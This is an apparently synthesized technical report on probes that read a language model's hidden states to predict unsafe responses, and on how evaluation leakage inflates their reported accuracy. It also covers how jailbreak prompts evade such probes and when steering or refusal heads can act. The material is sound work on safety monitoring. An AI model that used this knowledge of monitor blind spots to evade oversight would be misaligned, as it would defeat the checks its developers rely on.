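# Predicting unsafe language-model responses from internal states without information leakage

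## What a detector can know before the answer is written

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can produce responses that its developers consider unsafe, such as working instructions for a crime or advice that would hurt the person who followed it. Many safeguards are themselves models that check text, either the request before generation begins or the response once it exists. Other safeguards use the language model's internal states, the long vectors of numbers it computes during generation. A small classifier trained on these vectors, called a probe, can try to predict that a response will be unsafe before the response exists.

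A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses numbers that the model computes anyway. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) note in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that such a monitor can finish before the first token of the reply. If the probe works, an operator can refuse the request, reroute it or stop the generation before the user sees anything harmful.

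Researchers mostly build and test these probes on recordings. They let the model finish its response, save the text and the vectors, ask a judge whether the response was unsafe, and then train a classifier to predict the verdict. By then, the same file contains the whole response, its length and the verdict. If the probe's input includes any information from after the point where it is supposed to make its prediction, the probe will look better in testing than it will be in use.

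The general name for this is leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from data collection, sampling or preprocessing. The relationship disappears in real use, so it usually inflates the measured performance. Their survey found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In one example, a study predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included whether the patient took drugs to treat it. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) had earlier described leakage in terms of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available".

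Deciding which information a predictor can legitimately use is much easier for a language model than in medicine, where it takes domain knowledge and some debate. A language model generates text in a sequence of steps, so we can identify the step that produced each number in the recording.

### How a response comes into being

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat template places header tokens before the user's request and a few fixed tokens after it to open the assistant's turn. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes two stages of generation. In the prefill stage, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. In the decoding stage, it produces the response one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and feeds it back to the model. This repeats until the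 model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Each token passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. After every layer the token has a vector, its hidden state at that layer. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives the standard update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

where t is the token's position and l the layer. The attention term brings in information from tokens 1 to t. The MLP term (a small neural network, the "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at position t alone. Neither term draws on tokens after t, a restriction known as causal attention.

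The computation therefore has one order along the text and another up through the layers. Mishra and colleagues point out that no position before the last token of the user's instruction can represent the whole request, because earlier positions have no access to the rest of it. They also note that the model draws the first token of the reply from the last layer's state at the last template token, so that state must contain whatever determines how the reply opens.

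### Probes, judges and AUROC

Most probes are linear. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a typical one to detect whether an AI agent has read text containing planted malicious instructions. The probe computes z = w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of one hidden state h plus a constant, and converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that examples with planted instructions get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The researchers train a separate probe for each layer, using the hidden state just before the model generates its first output token.

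The labels used to train a detector of unsafe responses come from a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives every finished response to three language models, each of which returns 0 for safe or 1 for harmful. Mishra and colleagues use a rule that labels a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. In both cases the label is based on the finished text, so it does not exist until the response has been written.

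The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe response a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Suppose three unsafe responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no alarm threshold, but it can mislead because it doesn't show when the scores became available.

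### The information set

Take a detector that has to decide at response position t, using layer l. The following exist at that moment:

- the prompt, with the hidden states of every prompt token at every layer;
- response tokens 1 to t;
- the hidden states at every layer for response positions before t;
- the hidden states at position t from layers 1 to l.

We call this the information set at (t, l). A detector is valid if its decision depends only on the information set and on parameters fixed before the response began. These parameters include the probe's weights, the alarm threshold, the choice of layer and any constants for rescaling the inputs. The detector may also use quantities computed from the information set, such as its own earlier scores or the token probabilities at positions the model has already finished. The layer index matters because a probe on a late layer can run only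 after that layer has been computed, which leaves less time to act before the next token.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, also require that a token's score use only information available when the model generates that token. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for harmful dialogue, calls a decision prefix-measurable if it depends only on the prompt and the response so far. The decision is also same-pass if it uses numbers that ordinary decoding has already produced, without another run of the base model or repeated calls to a separate guard model. A guard that rereads the growing text every few tokens is slow, but it uses no later text, so it is prefix-measurable without being same-pass. The same-pass condition limits extra computation, and only prefix-measurability bears on whether the reported performance is real.

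A detector can be free of leakage and still be useless. *Before the Last Token* (2026) ran a harm probe over every token of the prompt and kept the highest score. This is valid because the model processes the entire prompt before it answers. But the rule flagged 100% of jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) and 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, so it could not tell the two sets apart.

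### One token's difference between papers

Papers differ by one token in how they number hidden states. Here, h(t, l) denotes the state at layer l at the position where the model has processed response token t. The state h(0, l) is therefore at the last token of the prompt, before the model has sampled any of the response. The model samples token t+1 from the top-layer state at position t.

Wang and colleagues number their states the same way. Their first state follows the first generated token, and they use index 0 for the state computed from the prompt alone. In *AERIC*, the state at step t is computed from the prompt and the tokens *before* t, so it is h(t−1) in this report's notation, and its first state is the one Wang and colleagues number 0. De Negri and colleagues describe the activation "when token r_t is generated", which could mean the state before or after r_t is processed. However,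 their simple text-based baselines count repetitions of the phrase *ending* at token t, so a score at t may use that token.

The model randomly draws its first token between h(0) and h(1). A detector at h(0) therefore has to forecast over every answer the model might give to the prompt. A detector at h(1) also has the opening token, and "Sorry" and "Sure" lead to very different forecasts. No part of the answer has reached the user at h(0), but by h(1) an interface that streams text without a buffer may already be showing the first token.

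The term "pre-answer state" needs similar care. For a model that answers at once, it means h(0) or the states of earlier prompt tokens. For a model that writes out its reasoning first, researchers may also count states partway through the reasoning, as long as the model has not yet stated an answer. Such a state can come after hundreds of generated tokens.

### A refusal and a compliance, token by token

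Suppose someone asks a language model how to get into a locked car, and it samples two responses. The first is a refusal, "I can't help with that." The second complies, "I would wedge the door open". If each word and the full stop count as one token, both responses have six tokens. The judge labels the second response unsafe. The scores are invented, as is the probe, which reads the newest hidden state at a fixed layer.

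| t | Refusal so far | Compliance so far | Newly available to a detector | Score (refusal / compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | (nothing) | all prompt states, including h(0) | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 1 | I | I | token 1, h(1) | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 2 | I can't | I would | token 2, h(2) | 0.2 / 0.6 |
| 3 | I can't help | I would wedge | token 3, h(3) | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| 4 | I can't help with | I would wedge the | token 4, h(4) | 0.1 / 0.9 |
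| 5 | I can't help with that | I would wedge the door | token 5, h(5) | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| 6 | I can't help with that. | I would wedge the door open | token 6, h(6) | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| End | end marker | end marker | length; mean and maximum over the response; which position was last; afterwards, the judge label | mean 0.18 / 0.78 |

At t = 0 and t = 1 the two runs have processed exactly the same tokens, so their hidden states are the same vectors, and every function of those vectors returns the same number for both. On this pair the AUROC at t = 1 is 0.5 for any valid detector, however clever. More training data would not help. If the model complies with this prompt half the time, 0.5 is simply the right answer. (The limit comes from the random sampling. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the prompt fixes the whole response. A perfect forecast at t = 0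 is then possible in principle, though nothing guarantees that a linear probe on one vector will find it.)

In the bottom row, the scores averaged over the response are 0.18 and 0.78, and the AUROC is 1. The scores did not separate until the runs diverged at the second token, so it would be misleading to describe a probe trained on averaged hidden states as predicting unsafe responses from internal states.

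Even the length of a response is not available to the detector until the model samples the end marker. At t = 6, the model has not yet sampled it for either response and could still continue.

### Why causal attention does not settle the matter

Causal attention prevents any single hidden state from depending on later tokens. Researchers routinely rely on this when they run a finished transcript through the model in one pass and collect the states at every position, expecting each one to match what the model computed during generation.

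Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe a test for prefix invariance, the property that if two sequences agree up to and including some position, the states at that position agree at every layer. The test is to run a sequence through the model, change only the last token, run it again and compare the states at all earlier positions. In a correct model the difference is exactly zero. The common shortcut is to inspect the attention mask, the table that determines which positions may attend to which. Across four architectures, Kim and colleagues planted 96 faults that let later tokens affect earlier states. Mask inspection found none of them, while the two-pass test found all 96 and identified the correct layer each time.

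The test also found an error in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both combine attention with another mechanism that processes text in chunks, of 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, and a coding error let information flow backward across the chunk boundaries. A test sequence shorter than one chunk would not have revealed it. Kim and colleagues do not study probes, but their finding implies that states from a replayed transcript in such a model could carry traces of tokens that had not yet been generated. A probe trained on those states would learn to depend on information it will never have during decoding.

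Correct models can also produce slightly different values during live decoding, when the software reuses cached results, than in a full pass. Kim and colleagues measured a maximum difference of about 0.0002 on one small, correct model. A difference that small is unlikely to affect a probe.

So for most models a replay is fine, position by position. The leak comes from what the researcher does next, which is to boil many states down to one number or to pick one state out of many. Several ordinary ways of doing so use the future:

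- An average over the response needs every state and the number of tokens. A running average over the tokens so far needs neither. The monitor in *AERIC* uses a version of this, m(t) = 0.3·g(t) + 0.7·m(t−1), where g is the newest raw score and m the smoothed one.
- The maximum over the response may lie at any token, including the last. A running maximum is valid, and so is an alarm that sounds the first time a score crosses a threshold fixed in advance.
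- A position relative to length, such as "the state a quarter of the way through", requires the length. "The state after token 20" does not.
- A position counted from the end, such as the last token or the tenth from last, requires knowing where the end is.

A valid token-by-token monitor becomes a whole-response score when someone computes an AUROC from its maximum over each response. De Negri and colleagues give an extreme example, using responses that fall into a repetition loop and run until they hit the token limit. A rule that assigns 1 to the final token of any response that hits the limit, and 0 to everything else, has an almost perfect AUROC on the maximum, even though it fires too late to warn anyone.

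Pooling over a finished response is legitimate when the task is to classify finished responses. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four pooled probes on that task, then ran the same probes as the text grew, so readers can compare how well the probes perform on finished and unfinished responses. They used responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and set the alarm thresholds for the second test on separate safe responses.

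| Probe | AUROC, full response | Harmful responses caught live | Safe responses with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Highest rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

AUROC and a catch rate are different quantities, so the drop from 0.972 to 61.8% does not measure the size of a leak. Comparing rows is more informative. On full responses, the last-token probe and the rolling-mean probe are nearly tied. Live, the last-token probe misses 38% of harmful responses, while the rolling-mean probe misses 9% and raises less than an eighth as many false alarms. This is likely because the final token of a complete response summarises it in a way that a token in mid-sentence does not. The problem is not limited to hidden states. A text classifier that Guan and colleagues fine-tuned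 for the purpose had an AUROC of 0.995 but caught only 57.5% of harmful responses live.

For the rolling-mean probe, the reported median position of the first alarm is 0.143 of the response's length. This fraction is fine as a description after the fact, but it could mean token 14 of 100 or token 143 of 1,000, and it doesn't show whether the harmful part had already begun.

### What judge labels may do

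A judge labels a response only after it is written, so a detector cannot use a new response's label to predict whether that response will be unsafe. Training a probe requires labels, but they can come from earlier responses, provided the detector is fixed before the new response starts. These earlier labels have three permitted uses: training the weights, setting thresholds and other choices on held-out data, and scoring the finished detector on a test set.

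The training target can even depend explicitly on later events. In *AERIC*, one part of the monitor learns from a label that equals 1 when the first harmful token is at most 16 tokens ahead. That label can't be computed during generation, but it is used only in training to set weights that then stay fixed.

Another way to prevent leakage is to record the detector's score before generating the text to be labeled, so that the labels cannot influence the score. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with SingProbe, a probe that scores responses during decoding. The experiment records the score at a given point in the response, then samples eight continuations from that point for a judge to label.

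Labels must not be used as inputs to the detector or to choose the test items, positions, layers or thresholds. Hardly anyone feeds the label in directly, so leakage usually comes through these choices.

A researcher who trains 32 probes, one per layer, and reports the best test result has used the test labels to select a layer, so some of the winning margin will be luck. Kapoor and Narayanan list this among their eight types of leakage, as feature selection on the training and test sets together. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) avoids it with nested cross-validation. Its probe predicts from the prompt's hidden states whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. In each of 50 random splits, the procedure chooses the layer and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) using only the training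 portion, then evaluates once on the remaining fifth of the data. The mean AUROC is 0.881. To check whether the probe has merely learned which problems are long, the researchers also test prompt length alone, which gets 0.657, and linearly remove it from the hidden states, after which the probe still gets 0.842. Relying on prompt length would not be leakage, since it is known before the model answers, but it would make the hidden states much less interesting.

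Thresholds work the same way. In the car example, any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6 raises an alarm at t = 2, before "wedge", and raises none on the refusal. Choosing 0.55 because it works on these two responses would be fitting the threshold to the test data. De Negri and colleagues set their threshold on validation responses and don't change it afterward.

Token position tends to leak the label because of where researchers cut the text. If they read the compliant response just before its first harmful word, at t = 2, and the refusal at its last token, t = 6, the label determines which position they read. A probe could then score well by distinguishing the middle of a sentence from its end.

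Splitting the data can also cause leakage. Researchers often sample several responses to each prompt. If these were split at random between training and test data, the same prompt would appear in both, with an identical vector at t = 0, and a probe could do well by memorizing prompts. De Negri and colleagues, who sample ten responses per prompt, avoid this by assigning all of a prompt's responses to either training or test data. A random split would count as leakage under Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, which includes dependence between training and test samples unless the claim is about data with the same dependence.

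Choosing test items by label is the hardest case to judge, because there is usually a good reason for it. Wang and colleagues properly set each layer's weight from validation results and fix the alarm threshold at 0.5, but they keep a response only if all three judges agree on its label, in the test set as well as the training set. By their own vote counts, this removes 852 of 3,481 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, about 24%, and 13% of those from Qwen3-8B. The remaining labels are surely cleaner, but the remaining responses are probably also easier to classify. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, and they count this as leakage because the test set no longer represents the population that the claims are about. They add that borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so excluding them is likely to make the results look too good. A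 clinic still has to diagnose such cases, and an alarm on a running model has to classify every response before any judge has voted, with nothing to mark the ones on which the judges would disagree.

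## Predicting behaviour from the prompt alone

The simplest way to keep response tokens out of a detector's input is to run the detector before the model starts responding. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) train linear probes that read a single hidden state, h(0) at the last token of the prompt, and predict properties of the whole response. These properties include whether the model will refuse, whether it will follow a requested format, and which answer it will give after explaining its reasoning.

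Ashok and May posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in September for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They trained the jailbreak probe on different labels in the two versions, and they claim a reduction in jailbreaking only in the published one. In the February version, they report how often the probe makes a prediction at all.

### From saved responses to a threshold

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. Llama-3.1-8B writes an explanation first (a "chain of thought") and then gives its answer, B. A reader can guess the answer once the model has written that these cells break down bone, but the opening word, "Osteoclasts", fits either option. Ashok and May wanted to know whether the hidden state already carries the answer before that word. Their procedure in the February version is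 as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts. Save each response, along with the hidden state at the last prompt token. For the classification tasks this is the state at layer 18 of 32.
2. Label each response from its text, for example by reading off the final answer or checking whether the output has exactly three bullet points.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the saved state.
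4. On separate validation prompts, find the lowest confidence threshold q such that the probe is right at least 90% of the time when its confidence is q or higher.
5. On a new prompt, issue the prediction if the probe's confidence reaches q. Otherwise defer, which means letting the model write its response as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, defer on every prompt.

Suppose there are 1,000 validation prompts, and the probe is right on 780 of them. That's 78%, which is too low. Among the 400 prompts where its confidence is at least 0.8, it is right on 352, or 88%. Among the 300 where its confidence is at least 0.85, it is right on 270, which is 90%. If no lower threshold also passes, q is 0.85 and the probe will commit on roughly 30% of new prompts. (These numbers are invented.)

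Deferral handles prompts that don't determine the outcome. Ashok and May point out that if the written explanation has any influence on the answer, the prompt's hidden state will in some cases contain too little information to predict that answer.

This design is among the least prone to leakage. The labels affect only the probe's weights and threshold, and every classification dataset uses the same layer, so there is little opportunity to pick whichever layer happens to score best on each test.

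### How often the probe commits, and how often it is right

Accuracy here means agreement with what the model went on to do, which Ashok and May call consistency. It has nothing to do with whether the model's answer was correct. These are their February results for refusals and format errors:

| Predicted behaviour | Test prompts | Share on which the probe commits | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
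| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | two question-answering datasets | over 8% | at least 84% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | a third such dataset | 0% | none issued |

The share of prompts on which a system commits to a prediction varies widely. If a system commits on 15% of prompts, the other 85% need another safeguard, however accurate its predictions are. Format errors were easier to predict when the required format was three bullet points than when it was JSON, a structured data format with named fields.

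The high share on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign requests, comes from a somewhat artificial setting. Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest, so the probe predicts how well the model follows that instruction.

Combined accuracy can also be high when most alarms are false. Suppose the probe commits on 100 prompts, giving the all-clear on 85 and raising an alarm on 15. If 83 of the all-clears and 7 of the alarms are right, the accuracy is 90%, but more than half the alarms are false. The rule in step 4 would accept this result because it pools both kinds of prediction. An operator who plans to act on the alarms needs a separate accuracy figure for them.

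The probes did worst at predicting whether the model would be confident in its response, typically making a prediction for around 4% of prompts. In one version of this task, the choice of examples causes leakage. Ashok and May measure confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote. They keep the quarter of responses with the highest perplexity and the quarter with the lowest, and discard the middle half. In deployment, the probe will also be given prompts whose responses fall in the middle half, and those are probably the hardest cases.

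The method can also save computation. On 27 text-classification datasets, Ashok and May return the probe's prediction when the probe is confident and otherwise let the model reason in writing. This cuts the number of forward passes (runs of the model, one per generated token) by 65% on average, and the largest loss of accuracy on any dataset is 1.34%. Average accuracy rises by 0.46%, probably because the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong anyway, so some of the probe's mispredictions are the correct option.

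### Checking the 91% reduction in jailbreaking

The published *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May) claims in its abstract that an early-warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%. The label for this experiment is positive only if the request is malicious and the model doesn't refuse it. That is closer to what an operator cares about than the February label, which recorded only whether the model refused and so treated an answered recipe request the same as an answered bomb request.

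Ashok and May report that the success rate of jailbreaks falls from 30% to 2.7%, a reduction of 91% ((30 − 2.7)/30 = 0.91). If the model answers normally whenever the probe defers, then deferring on a jailbreak that would have worked lets the attacker succeed. The system must therefore have raised an alarm on about 91% of such jailbreaks, and either deferred on or mistakenly cleared the remaining 9%.

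The 91% reduction in jailbreaking would be the same however many benign requests the alarm blocked, and a system that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%. To judge the alarm, we also need the share of benign requests it blocks, which matters more in ordinary use than in a test set full of attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious, and the model would comply with 3 of those. The alarm would stop 2.7 of the 3 on average. If it also blocked 5% (a made-up figure) of the 990 benign requests, it would block about 50 of them, or 18 for each jailbreak prevented.

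### What the statistical guarantee covers

The published abstract also claims "provable bounds" on the probes' error. These come from conformal prediction, a method that replaces a classifier's single guess with a set of labels and controls how often the set misses the true one. In its standard form, the researcher picks an error rate α, say 0.1. For each of n validation examples, they compute the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The threshold q̂ is the score at rank (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For a new prompt, the set contains every label whose own 1 − p is at most q̂. It then holds that

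P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over all prompts, including those where the set is useless. When there are two possible labels, the set can contain both, which makes it correct but uninformative. Suppose the method returns both labels on 70 out of 100 prompts and a single label on the other 30, of which 20 are right. The sets contain the true label for 90 of the 100 prompts, which meets the 90% guarantee, but only 67% of the single-label predictions are correct.

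In the February version, Ashok and May instead treat an empty set as a deferral and state the bound as though it applied to the predictions issued. The bound does carry over to those predictions if no set contains two labels. But an empty set never contains the true label, so a method that meets a 90% bound can defer on at most 10% of prompts on average. Their probe defers on up to 85% of prompts in KnownUnknown, which is impossible under that bound.

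The explanation is that their experiments use the threshold search in step 4 instead of the standard rule. The search targets accuracy on the prompts where the probe commits, which an operator would want to control, but it can't guarantee that accuracy because it doesn't account for chance variation in the validation sample. If 30 validation prompts clear the threshold and the probe is right on 27, the observed accuracy is exactly 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes makes this worse, since some thresholds pass by chance. A stricter version could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 90%, with a correction for the number of thresholds tried, but the probe would then defer more often. One would expect an uncorrected search to produce misses like the 84% accuracy on one of the JSON datasets, where the target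 was 90%.

### What it assumes about new prompts

Even the standard guarantee requires the validation prompts and the new prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that common measures of uncertainty, such as token probabilities, can become unreliable when the prompts in deployment differ from those used for calibration. They propose scores based on internal states instead. Better scores may make the method more useful, but they can't restore the guarantee if the new prompts aren't exchangeable with the validation prompts.

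Jailbreaks fit this assumption especially poorly. Their writers look for prompts that existing safeguards miss, and can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Researchers at Anthropic, who compared probes with other prompt classifiers, caution that probes may be relatively less robust to direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

Jailbreaks can evade a probe even when they aren't designed to. *Before the Last Token* trained probes on the final prompt token in three models, using only plainly worded harmful and benign prompts. The probes caught most of the plainly worded harmful prompts, but they missed many jailbreaks and raised false alarms on some benign prompts that touched on safety topics. Calibrating a threshold on the plainly worded prompts would not have revealed either problem.

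Ashok and May tested their probes on unfamiliar datasets, but only for multiple-choice questions and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they trained and calibrated the probe on all the others. The probes saved 81% of computation on average, up from 65% in the earlier tests, but lost more accuracy, 2.3%. Overconfidence on unfamiliar prompts would produce this pattern, because the probes would commit more often when they should have deferred. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the 65% average covers a wider range of tasks.

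Choosing internal features that drive the model's answer may help here. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to predict whether a model's output will be correct. On unfamiliar data, they did better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. An ordinary linear probe uses anything in the hidden state that correlated with the label in training, whether or not it drives the answer.

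### Long outputs, early tokens and missing knowledge

Ashok and May list longer outputs as one of the method's limits. This is plausible, because more tokens between the prompt and the outcome give random sampling more chances to change the result, but their evidence is thin. They report correlations with the probe's accuracy of −6.1% for output length and −0.41% for input length. Read as correlation coefficients, these are −0.061 and −0.0041, so output length would account for less than half a percent of the variation in accuracy. Most of these tasks call for a short explanation and an answer, so length could still matter much more for responses that run to thousands of tokens. Even then, an operator couldn't use output length to decide when to distrust the probe, because it isn't in the information set at h(0).

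The position of the probe within the prompt makes a much bigger difference. On CosmoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens performed close to chance. Accuracy rose gradually and then jumped near the final token, as we would expect from causal attention. More worryingly, the probes were slightly more confident on early tokens than on late ones, so a confidence threshold set at the final token would let through many guesses if applied to earlier tokens.

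The final token does not always have the most useful information. In *Before the Last Token*, the jailbreaks that a probe at the end of the prompt missed often contained signs of harmful content earlier in the user's text. Early tokens can reveal what a request contains even if they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to the whole request.

The last limit concerns knowledge that the model lacks. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but the probes performed near chance. They suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge that the hidden state already encodes well. The question format probably contributed. Each question had two options, so a probe that reliably predicted the model's errors would also reveal the correct answers, and would therefore be better at the questions than the model.

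Mathematics and programming problems don't have this feature, because knowing that an attempt will fail doesn't give away the solution. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found that linear probes on a model's internal states before generation could predict whether it would succeed at such problems much better than question length or word frequencies could. The earlier result on code correctness is consistent with this. So it is sometimes possible to predict from the prompt whether a model will be right, at least where a problem's difficulty is easier to recognise than its answer.

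### Recognising the kind of prompt

Malice is a property of the prompt, and so is difficulty for a given model. A probe on h(0) can therefore do well by detecting the kind of prompt, without any information about how the model will respond to that particular prompt. Suppose half the requests in a test are malicious, and the model answers all the benign ones and 30% of the malicious ones. A classifier that predicted a refusal for every malicious request and an answer for every benign one would be right 85% of the time.

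The same explanation could account for the reduction in jailbreaking. A filter that blocked every malicious request and nothing else would reduce jailbreaking by 100%, even without access to the model. Such a filter would be valid and very useful, but its success wouldn't be evidence that hidden states predict responses. To provide that evidence, the probe would have to distinguish the malicious requests that the model answers from the ones it refuses.

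## Which layers can be read in time to act

A detector of unsafe responses has to determine whether a request is malicious and whether the model will answer or refuse it. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a small probe for each question and uses the combined result to change how the model writes its reply.

SafeSwitch acts on a prediction by changing the output head, a large matrix at the top of the model that turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the probes predict an unsafe response, the software replaces the normal head with a refusal head, which Han and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals that GPT-4 wrote. The rest of the model stays the same, so the software can reuse everything it has already computed. The probes must make their prediction before the software applies the head, which limits how deep in the model they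 can read.

### Two probes and their product

The first probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the second estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

p(unsafe response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

The refusal head takes over if the product of the two probes' scores exceeds 0.5. Suppose the first probe gives a harmful request 0.95. If the second gives 0.1, because the model seems likely to refuse anyway, the product is about 0.1 and the refusal head does not take over. If the second gives 0.9, the product is about 0.86 and it does. The rule is a bit lenient with middling scores, since two scores of 0.7 multiply to 0.49, just below the threshold.

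Han and colleagues got the idea from plots of the hidden states. In the deeper layers, the line that best separated safe from unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated refused from answered requests, which suggests that the model represents safety and refusal separately.

The training data come mostly from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request. An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), describes how GPT-4 wrote a harmless version of each request with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became one for desserts to serve at a friend's party. The shared structure makes it hard for the probes to succeed by recognising a style of writing. Some ordinary reading-comprehension questions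 brought the total to 11,000 instructions, with 80% used for training and 20% for evaluation.

Results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe responses that the detector catches). For probes at the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B, F1 rises with depth and exceeds 85% in the last few layers. The two-stage design scores at least 4 points higher than a single probe trained directly on whether the response was harmful. Probe size hardly matters. Single-stage probes on the final layer scored between 84.2% and 86.2%, whether they had one layer of weights or four.

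The probes' mistakes are fairly intuitive. They flagged "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and missed a request for an insult that came third in a list, after questions about quantum computers and linked lists.

In *Before the Last Token*, final-token probes that follow the SafeSwitch design missed many jailbreaks. Each jailbreak in that test puts one of the plain harmful requests inside an adversarial template, such as role play.

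| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreak versions | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Benign XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The refusal head turns on only when the probe fires, so it can't stop jailbreaks that the probe misses. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more benign prompts, and the false-alarm rates are already high.

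### What can still change after each layer

Take a model with L = 32 layers that has just received a prompt. The order of events is:

1. Layers 1 to 32 process the prompt in turn. The state h(0, l) exists as soon as layer l has finished.
2. The output head turns h(0, 32) into probabilities for the first token.
3. The software samples token 1 and may show it to the user.
4. Token 1 passes through layers 1 to 32, which produces h(1, 1) to h(1, 32), and the output head gives probabilities for token 2.

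A probe on layer l can only influence what comes after h(t, l) in this sequence, so each kind of action has a latest usable layer.

**Changing a later layer in the same pass.** Some safeguards use activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states partway up the model to push it towards refusing. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao use the outputs of the model's MLP terms to decide when to steer. If steering changes the computation in layer k, the decision has to be ready before layer k starts. The newest state available is then h(t, k−1), so the latest usable layer is k − 1, and a probe on the last layer, L, is always too late.

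**Changing or blocking the next token.** The output head runs after the last layer, L, so a probe can use any layer, including L. SafeSwitch is an example. A simpler system could use the same prediction to replace the reply with a fixed refusal.

A probe can read any layer if its purpose is to stop a response already under way, and its result can even arrive late. For example, if the probe runs alongside the model and takes 50 milliseconds, while the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds (invented speeds), the model will write another two or three tokens before the result arrives. That is a small part of a 500-token response, but the user may already have seen those tokens.

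| Action | Latest usable layer | Can a final-layer probe do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change layer k in the same pass | k − 1 | No |
| Change or block the next token | L | Yes |
| Stop the response later | L, with time to spare | Yes |

A detector can leak information from later layers as well as from later tokens. Suppose an operator wants to steer at layer 15 and cites the F1 score of a probe on layer 32. The probe uses no response tokens, but its score depends on 18 layers of computation that won't have run when steering has to start. The relevant score is the one for layer 14, which may be much lower. The operator could instead run the prompt through layer 32, read the probe there, and then run the prompt again with steering on. This is valid, but it requires a second pass over the prompt.

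Han and colleagues measure how long a detector has to wait with the formula

T(i, l) = i + l/L

where i is the number of response tokens already decoded. Halfway up the model at the last prompt token, T is 0.5. At the final layer it is 1, and at the final layer after three decoded tokens it is 4. The formula gets the order of events right but is a poor guide to seconds, because it counts the pass over a long prompt the same as the much quicker pass over one new token.

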